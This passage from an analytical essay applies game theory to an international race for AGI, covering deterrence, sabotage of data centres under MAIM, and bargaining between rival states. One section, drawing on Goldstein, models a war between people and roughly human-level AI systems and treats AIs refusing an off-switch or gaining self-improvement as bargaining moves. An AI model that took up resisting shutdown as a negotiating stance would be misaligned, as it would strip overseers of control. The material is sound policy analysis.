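If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, the left side is 2. If the shared cost is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and restraint is better for both countries. A warning shot could matter a good deal in this model because it could move the countries from the first situation to the second. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also reports that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

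Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low mainly because 10 is so much larger than 1. They set those payoffs far apart because they think even the winner of a race would face a high risk of war, of losing control of its AI, and of tyranny at home.

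Holding back might even be the best response to a rival who races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which a state that pauses may still win, and its AI is then safe, while a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. One state's restraint therefore lowers the danger even if its rival races, and whether restraint is the better choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states when a modest edge in capability usually decides the race. The harm from a catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

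| What the loser keeps of the value of a safe win | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Catastrophe costs at least 1.6 | At least 8.9 |
| 30% | At least 0.8 | At least 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a pause looks limited now, though they think the perceived danger is rising. The 15% is their own reading of expert surveys, whose results vary widely.

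Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes deployment in a race already under way, where the rival accelerates by default. That is a judgement about how governments and companies now behave, and it may be right. But the cancellation effect assumes this behaviour, so the main question becomes how the rival can be expected to act. Tan thinks reliable monitoring could calm the early stages of a race, since a leader that knew its rival was far behind could take its time over safety. Near the end, monitoring could do the opposite, because a laggard that learned its rival was about to deploy might launch an unsafe system first.

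### Tan's two remedies

Tan does not expect voluntary pauses to work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes to change them in two ways.

The first is a liability that only the leader pays. Before deployment, a state or company would put money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and it would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. This cost does not cancel out, because the follower pays nothing. With S = 0, Tan calculates that the deposit must equal 2D for the leader to wait as long as is best for both states together. In the earlier example D is 100, so the deposit is 200 and the preemption trigger rises from 10 to 60.

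Under Tan's formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI goes wrong, which happens one time in five in the example, but under the rule he describes, the leader loses it whenever there is no certificate. If the leader were certain to lose the deposit, it would need to be only 40. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and he recommends the liability mainly for severe but survivable disasters, where even a partial deposit would raise the trigger. Collecting the deposit is a larger obstacle. A government can demand one from a company, but two rival superpowers have no authority above them.

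The second remedy is to share the prize through a treaty or a "windfall clause" that would commit the winner to pass on some of its gains. The next table continues the example with D = 100.

| Follower's share (S) | Preemption trigger | Survival trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 35 |
| 25% | 20 | 47 |
| 40% | 50 | 58 |
| 42% | 60 | 60 |

The two triggers meet when the follower gets about 42%, and the suicide region disappears. At an equal split, being first brings no advantage at all, so no state would hurry. Tan's formula for the necessary share is:

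(1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

The required share rises with D but never exceeds a half. The remedy works only if the follower believes a winner with overwhelming power will keep its promise.

### What the follower gets

Tan's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that S, the follower's share, is close to zero. He supports it by citing the expectation that the first AGI will dominate every domain, which amounts to expecting that a DSA is possible. His model shows what follows from that assumption but isn't independent evidence for it. Abraham and colleagues instead give the second country a positive payoff, because it can adopt the technology once the first has developed it. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep rough military parity. If the follower's share were 25%, Tan's preemption trigger would double and states would wait longer, but there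 would still be a wide region in which they deploy at an expected loss.

The assumption may also be too mild. Tan writes that the loser's sovereignty would come to an end, yet his formula gives the loser zero. If being dominated costs the follower L, leading becomes better than following when:

(1 − 2S)πX + πL > I

In the example, if the follower gets no share, a state will race whenever L is above 10, even if AGI is worth nothing.

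In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to reason similarly, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that governments might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

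In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the decision to build superintelligence depends on how bad American leaders think Chinese dominance would be compared with human extinction. Suppose they believe they have a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence they build, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building it cuts the chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 10%, so they build it.

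The answer changes if they think extinction is worse than being dominated. If China's superintelligence also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would bring a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building would bring a 10% chance of extinction. Holding back is then better if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as being dominated. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling wartime fears that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

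## The case that fighting over AI would cost more than it wins

The condition for attacking a leader's AI project is p(V + L) > (1 − p)c. Most of the disagreement is about L, the cost of living under the leader's dominance, and c, the extra harm that a failed attack brings. Tan and others who expect a fight think L is enormous, because the loser would give up its independence for good. Their critics doubt that a lead in AI would bring that much power over a nuclear-armed rival. They also argue that c is enormous, since it includes the risk of nuclear retaliation.

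### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that L is small, in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI, which he takes to include superintelligence, would not let its owner conquer a state with well-protected nuclear weapons.

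In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's population. A nuclear power can destroy cities without winning a battle, so its safety no longer depends on the size of its army or economy. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. By the same reasoning, a country made much richer by AI still could not invade a nuclear power.

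AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds. Even if each step worked 99.9% of the time, a plan with 1,000 steps and no backups would succeed only about 37% of the time.

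The target can also make the task harder, even without AGI of its own, by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and choosing its moves by a physical coin toss that no computer could predict. A perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

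If Fearon is right, the leader's AI might help it win disputes over territory that its rival values less than survival, but it would not end the rival's independence. L would then be much smaller than c, because losing an advantage in a regional dispute does far less harm than nuclear retaliation.

Fearon does not think the transition would be safe. AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that had not yet adapted, and the race to adapt would also be dangerous. He thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

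His argument also depends on limits to what AGI can do. He names some, such as the laws of physics and the impossibility of predicting very complex events, but admits that they are loose. If AGI had no limits, he writes, no policy could protect anyone, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. So he and those who expect a fight agree about what would follow if L were unlimited. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can yet say what it would be. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

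### What a military lead can achieve

Conventional war also gives reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that intelligence has limited value against a capable enemy. Such an enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany took a great risk when it conquered France in 1940. If the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might find the best plan available, but that plan could still fail.

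Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and netting, and any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's main target. An army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its equipment, so factory output would limit what it could do. Even a complete victory might not bring control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

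These examples are less reassuring than Weisiger suggests. The German gamble succeeded, and France lost its independence within weeks. Afghanistan and Iraq show how hard it is to govern a hostile population with human soldiers and officials, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Weisiger's strongest point, which Fearon also makes, is that no sensible government would attempt a disarming strike when one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

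A winner might also choose not to use its power. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a DSA from an overwhelming strategic advantage, which would let its holder achieve its aims while giving up almost nothing. A state with only a DSA might decide that subduing China was not worth the lost trade and diverted resources. This possibility lowers the expected value of L, but a rival relying on it would be trusting its survival to the winner's later decisions.

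### Could anyone get far enough ahead?

Even if very advanced AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, its owner would need a large enough lead over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the idea that some level of AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below that level. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

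They give several reasons why leads may stay small. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, making it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. Followers can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers. Spies can steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. On a five-level security scale, AI companies generally reach the second or third level, and only the fifth would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state.

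A lead might also grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that if AI systems find better ways to train their successors, and the gains don't quickly run out, the leader could pull away. Delaney adds that China might not be able to compete even with stolen American models, because it has less computing power to run them on.

A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI is improving. If AI improves extremely fast once it does its own research, as Aschenbrenner expects, a few months would mean a very large gap in capability. If it does not, a state that lets its rival finish first can expect to catch up, so the value it places on the future is not close to zero.

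Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a DSA is hard to obtain because rivals would sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. That may be true, but it does not support the view that rivals will stay at peace.

### When would a nuclear power attack?

Burdette and Demelash assumed that rapid progress towards AGI would continue and asked whether leaders would then go to war. They applied their framework of variables to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They thought war was more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

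In the more likely case, the attacker is the owner, a state that already has AGI and attacks a rival that is about to build its own. The Hawk-Dove game has no such move, because its owners fight only when an intruder arrives. The owner may attack because AGI would already have made it stronger. At even odds of success, an attack is worthwhile only if V + L is greater than c, but at a 90% chance V + L need only exceed a ninth of c. The owner would also know from experience what AGI was worth. On the other hand, if it held back it would stand to lose only its monopoly, which is a smaller loss than its independence, and nuclear retaliation would harm it as much as anyone else.

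In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project, and each changes a different part of the condition for attacking:

- Denial: the leader hides or hardens its facilities, which lowers p, the chance that an attack succeeds.
- Punishment: the leader threatens to retaliate, which raises c.
- Reassurance: the leader offers transparency or shares technology, which lowers L.

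The threat of punishment is a poor deterrent to covert attacks because a government might never prove who had hacked a training run, sabotaged a power line or killed a researcher. Everyone would know who had launched a missile strike, so the fear of nuclear war is a strong reason to expect no missile strikes but a much weaker reason to expect no sabotage.

Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government may attack a rival that it thinks is close to being able to launch one. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but if they say little, they can only hope that AI proves stabilising when it arrives.

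### Using sabotage to deter a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, first by covertly damaging its training runs and then, if necessary, by destroying its data centres. They argue that states are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states announce how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build them far from cities.

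MAIM is designed to change V and C. Sabotage lowers the prize a state can expect from seeking dominance and adds the loss of its project to what it risks by trying. Remote data centres reduce c for the saboteurs, because an attack that kills few people is less likely to provoke a war. The ownership convention lets whoever holds a prize keep it, but under MAIM nobody may have it.

Whether the threat deters depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Let G be what dominance is worth to the state that seeks it, M what it loses if rivals wreck its project, and s the chance that they succeed. Trying for dominance pays when:

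(1 − s)G > sM

| Value of dominance (G) | Sabotage deters if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|
| 5 times M | 83% of the time |
| 25 times M | 96% of the time |
| 100 times M | 99% of the time |

The larger the prize, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter anyone from pursuing it. Those who believe AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage therefore have the most reason to want this deterrent and the most reason to doubt it would work. Repeated attacks could help, since the saboteurs do not have to succeed the first time.

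The proposal drew many replies in 2025. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes he thought it needed to meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a commentary, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also collected the arguments on both sides, reduced MAIM to three premises and gave his own probability for each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state threatening sabotage.

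| Premise | Probability | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | China's nuclear weapons may still protect it, or it may not see the danger coming |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | It may move its AI underground, or think that China is bluffing |

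Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. This is not the probability of a peaceful balance, because the second premise requires China to carry out attacks. The probabilities are also Delaney's personal judgements, and the premises affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

Another objection is that nobody can say exactly what would justify sabotage. Everyone would recognise a nuclear strike, but AI improves gradually, and a state could enlarge its projects in steps too small to provoke a response. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also start with cyberattacks and escalate slowly, which would show the United States what China would not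 tolerate before either side used missiles.

Some critics would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, including attacks by rivals with AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In the game, resilience lowers L, because a state that can withstand a rival's AI loses less by letting the rival finish. Unlike sabotage, resilience gives the rival little reason to feel threatened.

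### How long restraint can last

States might also leave each other alone because racing is dangerous. In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual restraint is stable when the shared loss from a reckless race, K, is greater than the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B). Tan reaches the opposite result because he assumes the rival will deploy anyway.

Abraham and colleagues have a second model that helps to show when restraint might last. Development proceeds in rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Write q for the chance that it arrives in a given round. Both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, and from the next round on both accelerate. A country that breaks the agreement is therefore ahead for only one round, and the lead matters only if AGI arrives in that round. If both speeds bring the same returns while the countries wait for AGI, their formula reduces to:

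K > q(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With the earlier values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, restraint in a single choice required K above 2. In the repeated game, K must exceed only 0.2 if AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, but 1.8 if the chance is nine in ten. Restraint is easiest to maintain while AGI is far off. As it gets closer, a broken agreement becomes harder to punish in time, and the countries approach the situation Tan describes.

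This result depends on two conditions. The first is that each country can quickly detect when its rival accelerates. A round in the model lasts as long as a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If that takes years, q is high even when AGI is not close. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that restraint requires ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

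The other condition is that a country gives up little by holding back in the meantime. Faster development probably also brings better products and larger profits before AGI arrives. If a country that develops faster gains an extra 0.5 per round, whatever its rival does, then with q at one in ten, K must be above 4.7 instead of 0.2. A modest commercial advantage can undermine restraint more than the prize does, because a country collects it in every round.

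People disagree about whether a race has already begun. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues see less evidence of a race between governments, and they do not find the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's public behaviour does not suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the United States has conditionally allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that China could feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race takes hold.

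### Why states might still risk nuclear war

Rendall and colleagues also share much of the scepticism about preventive war. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and attacking data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Even so, they think a state might risk nuclear war if the alternative was a rival with a DSA.

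An attack can be rational even if the state thinks nuclear war would be worse than domination. Suppose it thinks nuclear war would be 20 times as bad, that its rival will certainly dominate it if the project succeeds, and that an attack has an even chance of stopping the project. It should then attack if it puts the risk of the attack causing nuclear war below 2.5%. If it sees only a one in eight chance that the project would lead to domination, the limit falls to about 0.3%. So if governments share Fearon's doubts about a DSA, an attack would be much less attractive to them, but it could still be rational.

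Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more has an advantage even if its army is weaker. Nuclear weapons protect a country that is behind in AI from invasion, but they also let it threaten war over the leader's AI project. On this account, the country may accept very high risk if it believes its survival is at stake.

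War could also start by miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way states count missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and each may expect to win. Secret cyberattacks could make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems no longer worked.

They also worry about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An AI race would raise the stakes there and make a crisis more likely to turn into war. Delaney expects that once the two countries were fighting over the island, attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem much less extreme.

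## The case that rivals would bargain rather than fight

In the Hawk-Dove game, a contestant can fight for the prize or give it up, but rivals cannot agree to divide it, as states can. Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting destroys something the two sides could have shared, there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to a war.

### Dividing a prize worth five times the cost

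Suppose two evenly matched rivals contest a prize worth 100 (V), and a fight would leave the loser 20 worse off (C). Each expects (100 − 20)/2 = 40 from fighting. A fight leaves the two sides with 80 in total and a deal leaves them with 100, so they can split the prize in a way that gives both more than 40. Both would then do better than by fighting, even though the prize is worth five times the loser's loss. In Fearon's example, both sides lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, so each expects 30 and even more splits are acceptable.

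The ownership convention fails here because it gives the owner 100 and the intruder nothing, while the intruder can expect 40 by attacking. An equal split removes that motive without needing anyone to enforce it. If one side tries to seize the other's half, the victim does better to resist, which brings 40 on average, than to give way and get nothing. The attacker can then expect only 40 instead of a certain 50. This is consistent with the proof that both sides always fight above the threshold, because that proof allows only the game's two moves, and a Dove surrenders everything to a Hawk. A split relies on a third strategy, in which each side leaves the other's half alone but fights for its own.

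If the rivals are unequal, the split has to reflect their strength. A side that would win three out of four fights expects 70 from fighting, and the weaker side expects 10. The stronger side will refuse an equal split, but any share for it between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting.

With these payoffs, the range of shares both rivals would accept is as wide as C, however large the prize. Equal rivals can settle between 40 and 60 when the prize is 100, and between 490 and 510 when it is 1,000. A deal is still possible with a larger prize, but the proportions of the split must match the rivals' relative strength more closely.

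Fearon concluded that a prize worth more than the fight cannot explain a war between rational states unless something also stops them from agreeing on a division. He considered three obstacles: private information, prizes that nobody can divide, and promises that one side would later break. He assumed that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival, though he thought Hitler might be an exception.

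### Disagreement about strength

Two rivals cannot reach a deal if both are too optimistic about winning. With a prize of V = 100 and C = 20, no split satisfies both if each thinks its chance of winning is above about 58%. With a prize of 1,000 and the same C, that threshold falls to about 51%.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had far better intelligence but could not correct Russia's overconfidence. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and proof would have revealed the plan of attack. Russia made no serious concessions, and Japan went to war.

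Fearon proved that an announcement changes nothing in his model if making it uses no resources and carries no risk. If a rival demanded less from states that sounded determined, every state would sound determined, so the rival would learn nothing from their words. German leaders discounted Russian warnings in 1914 for this reason. Their foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by taking steps that use resources or carry risk, such as mobilising troops, but those steps can bring on a war.

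States would have a lot to hide about advanced AI. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney points out that satellites can reveal a data centre's size but not which algorithms run on it. Secrecy will increase if companies keep their best models internal for longer. He thinks more openness would probably reduce the risk of war, though a government that learned how far ahead its rival was might also become more willing to attack.

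Openness might help less than the theory implies. Fearon argued that if secrets about military strength often caused wars, leaders would lose confidence whenever an opponent refused to back down, and he knew of no clear case of this. He thought disagreement might come more from leaders' limited ability to analyse something as complicated as a war. That may well apply to AI, whose capabilities Rendall and colleagues think are hard to measure.

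### Rivals who care about coming out ahead

Rivals who agree about their strength may still refuse a deal that would leave both better off. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2015) models how evolution would shape such decisions in a small group. Players meet in random pairs, and each pair can accept a given split of a prize or fight over it. In a fight, both sides spend resources, and the likely winner depends on their strength and spending.

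If two equally strong players simply want the highest payoff, each accepts any share of at least a quarter. Evolved players in a group of n demand more:

(1/4) · n/(n − 1)

| Players in the group | Smallest share an evolved player accepts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25.3% |
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 50% |

Evolution favours players who do better than the others, so in a small group a player can gain an advantage by fighting if the fight hurts its rival more than itself. With only two players, each refuses an offer of 49% of the prize, although each would then put effort worth half the prize into fighting and gain nothing on average. Both accept a split only if it exactly matches their chances of winning.

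Because few states are serious contenders in advanced AI, this result could apply to them, but only if evolution has shaped how governments decide. Konrad and Morath suggest that governments copy successful policies and that unsuccessful governments lose power, but this is hard to apply to a contest that may happen only once. The experiments they cite are better evidence that people behave as the result predicts. In one, equally strong players rejected unfavourable splits such as 30–70, although fighting left each with only about 12% of the prize on average.

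### Prizes that nobody can divide

A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and the throne could not be divided. Fearon still found indivisibility the least convincing of the three obstacles to a bargain, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

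A decisive strategic advantage looks indivisible, since two states cannot both dominate the world. Suppose the rivals drew lots for the right to build the AI that would bring it. With V = 100 and C = 20, the lottery is worth 50 to each side beforehand, which is better than a fight. But the loser of the draw gets nothing if it accepts the result and an expected 40 if it attacks, so it attacks. Aumann's coin toss failed in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. The political scientist Powell (2006) argued that the real difficulty is the rivals' inability to commit to a settlement, and that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war.

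### Promises that a stronger rival would break

Fearon called this difficulty a commitment problem. His example is two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can make a believable promise not to, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. States are in the same position if a surprise attack brings a large enough advantage. With V = 100 and C = 20, equal rivals have no stable split if whoever strikes first would win more than about 58% of the time, because each would then need more than half the prize to prefer peace.

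A commitment problem can also cause a preventive attack, and this case matters more for AI. Suppose the prize yields 10 a year, and each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so it is worth 100 in total. The leader and the laggard are evenly matched today. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize for good and the loser is left with a loss of 20.

Next year the leader will be stronger, and from then on it will leave the laggard only as much as the laggard could expect to get by fighting. The most the leader can offer now is this year's entire yield. The next table applies Fearon's model to these numbers.

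| Laggard's chance of winning from next year | What the best deal is worth to the laggard | What fighting now is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 40 |
| 45% | 41 | 40 |
| 40% | 35 | 40 |
| 20% | 14 | 40 |
| 0% | 10 | 40 |

If the laggard expects its chance of winning to fall below about 44%, it attacks now, even if the leader offers everything it has this year. The leader would promise a larger share in later years to avoid the war, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

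Raising the cost of war does not help until the cost is very high. A costlier war makes attacking now less attractive, but it also reduces what the laggard can demand later. In this example, the limit stays at 44% until the cost C reaches 80. Above 80, the laggard prefers even the worst deal to a war.

According to Fearon, the laggard fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about what Russia would do in the Balkans once its army had grown. Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk war, but he doubts it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

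A rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. Tan's proposal to share the proceeds of AGI would work the same way only if the leader handed over some of its power as well as promising money.

### Why a decisive advantage makes promises worthless

States keep treaties partly because other countries would punish a breach by cutting trade and military cooperation. Delaney argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such punishment to fear, so its rivals cannot rely on anything it promised beforehand, and the possibility of bargaining does not remove the case for attacking early. He thinks other countries would much prefer accepting a rival's superintelligence to risking nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth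 and leave them alone.

Delaney estimated a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage by developing superintelligence alone. A reader who had also looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%, arguing that new weapons would probably not remove a rival's ability to retaliate.

In the example, this disagreement decides whether there is a war. Suppose the laggard thinks that next year it will either lose all its bargaining power or stay evenly matched. Fighting is worth 40 to the laggard. The best deal is worth 42 if the laggard puts the chance of losing everything at 10%, but 28 at 50%, so it prefers the deal only if it puts that chance below one in six. This assumes that losing a war costs only a fifth of the prize. If losing cost more than 80, the laggard would take the deal at either probability. Losing a nuclear war would surely cost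 more than that, unless the laggard saw domination as a similar disaster.

### How a leader might show restraint

The leader could try to convince its rivals that it would not abuse a DSA. Patell and Guest examined how the United States might do this and found two general difficulties. A DSA would greatly increase what the leader could gain by breaking its word, so a penalty that seems severe today might seem trivial later. Governments and their aims also change, so rivals who trust the present one cannot be sure of the next, or of how the same people would behave with so much power.

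In their model, a promise binds an aggressive leader only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as domination would bring. Spending money to show goodwill achieves nothing, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid an early attack and then dominate its rivals anyway. The table lists the main options they considered.

| Option | How it would restrain the leader | Main weakness |
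|---|---|---|
| Public promises | The leader would lose its reputation by breaking them | Voters may not care, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion |
| AI that cannot or will not help to attack other countries | The leader would lack the means | Rivals could not easily check this, and the AI might still help to invent weapons or build a less restrained successor |
| Escrow | A third party would hold valuable assets, such as AI chips, and keep or destroy them if the leader attacked | The assets might be worth little to a country that AI had made far richer, or it might seize them back |
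| Active shields | The leader's weapons would fire only in response to an attack | They would have to make up most of its arsenal, and either side might deceive them |
| Automatic degradation | The leader's own key systems would shut down if it struck first | A false alarm could be disastrous, and the leader could build new systems without the mechanism |

Patell and Guest think escrow is among the more promising options because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the leader. Their best suggestion for the deposit is computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They concede that escrow, active shields and automatic degradation are far from anything the government would accept today.

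Patell and Guest also describe steps the United States could take soon. They expect no single step to be enough, but several together might be. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action. Some steps could backfire; for example, new rules for weapons designed by AI might make rivals think such weapons were nearly ready.

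If rivals were certain that the United States would get a DSA and use it against them, Patell and Guest think it would be hard to reassure them without technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful if rivals have doubts, as real governments would. Rivals might also need reassurance only until they caught up. In the example, a laggard would attack if it saw a 20% chance of losing everything but not if it saw a 15% chance, so a modest measure that lowered its estimate could prevent a war. The same measure would do almost nothing for a laggard that started out nearly certain of losing everything.

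Delaney suggests that AI might one day make lie detection good enough to show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. But it would show only what they intend now, and they might change their minds after gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

### When the rival is an AI system

Bargaining theory also applies when one contestant is not a state. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2026) used it to analyse a conflict between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and different goals. He left out much stronger systems, because a contestant that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain.

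In one of Goldstein's examples, fighting destroys a fifth of the resources at stake. Evenly matched sides then each expect 40% of the resources from a war, as in the example above, so people and AIs could both gain by dividing the resources peacefully. But Goldstein expects people and AIs to find this harder than states do.

One reason bargaining might fail is that neither side could easily judge who would win. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has been no war between people and AIs to learn from. Many people may also be so sure that AI systems will stay docile that they never consider making them an offer.

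Shifting power can also prevent a bargain. AI systems will probably keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps, so people could not trust them to keep a deal made today. Some deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems, and being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them. Fearon described the same problem with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

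Fearon found that rivals need not fight over something that shifts power between them if they can trade it in pieces small enough to change each side's odds of winning gradually. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over AI self-improvement, because permitting even a little would allow a small shift in power, but a small shift is less dangerous than a large one. Whether gradual trades would work here depends on whether AI abilities grow smoothly or in jumps.

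Goldstein also argues that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at boundaries both recognise, such as a coastline, a ban on poison gas or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. AI systems might have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. The difficulty of limiting a war would make it worse, but does not explain why one would start.

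To make bargaining easier, Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, property rights that would let AI systems trade with people, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. AI systems might also have a place in democratic politics. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems may improve other AI systems.

Agreed limits of this kind could also help rival states. In the example of the leader and the laggard, a deal is possible as long as a limit keeps the laggard's chance of winning above 44%. But the limit is itself a promise by whoever could pull ahead, and the laggard can rely on that promise only if it would notice a breach while still strong enough to respond.

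## How states and AI models have acted when a decisive advantage was in view

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) from AI. The nearest cases are from the history of nuclear weapons, where several governments had to choose between attacking, bargaining and accepting the situation as a rival got close to a bomb. Researchers have also put people and AI models into simulated crises.

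### Why strong states attack

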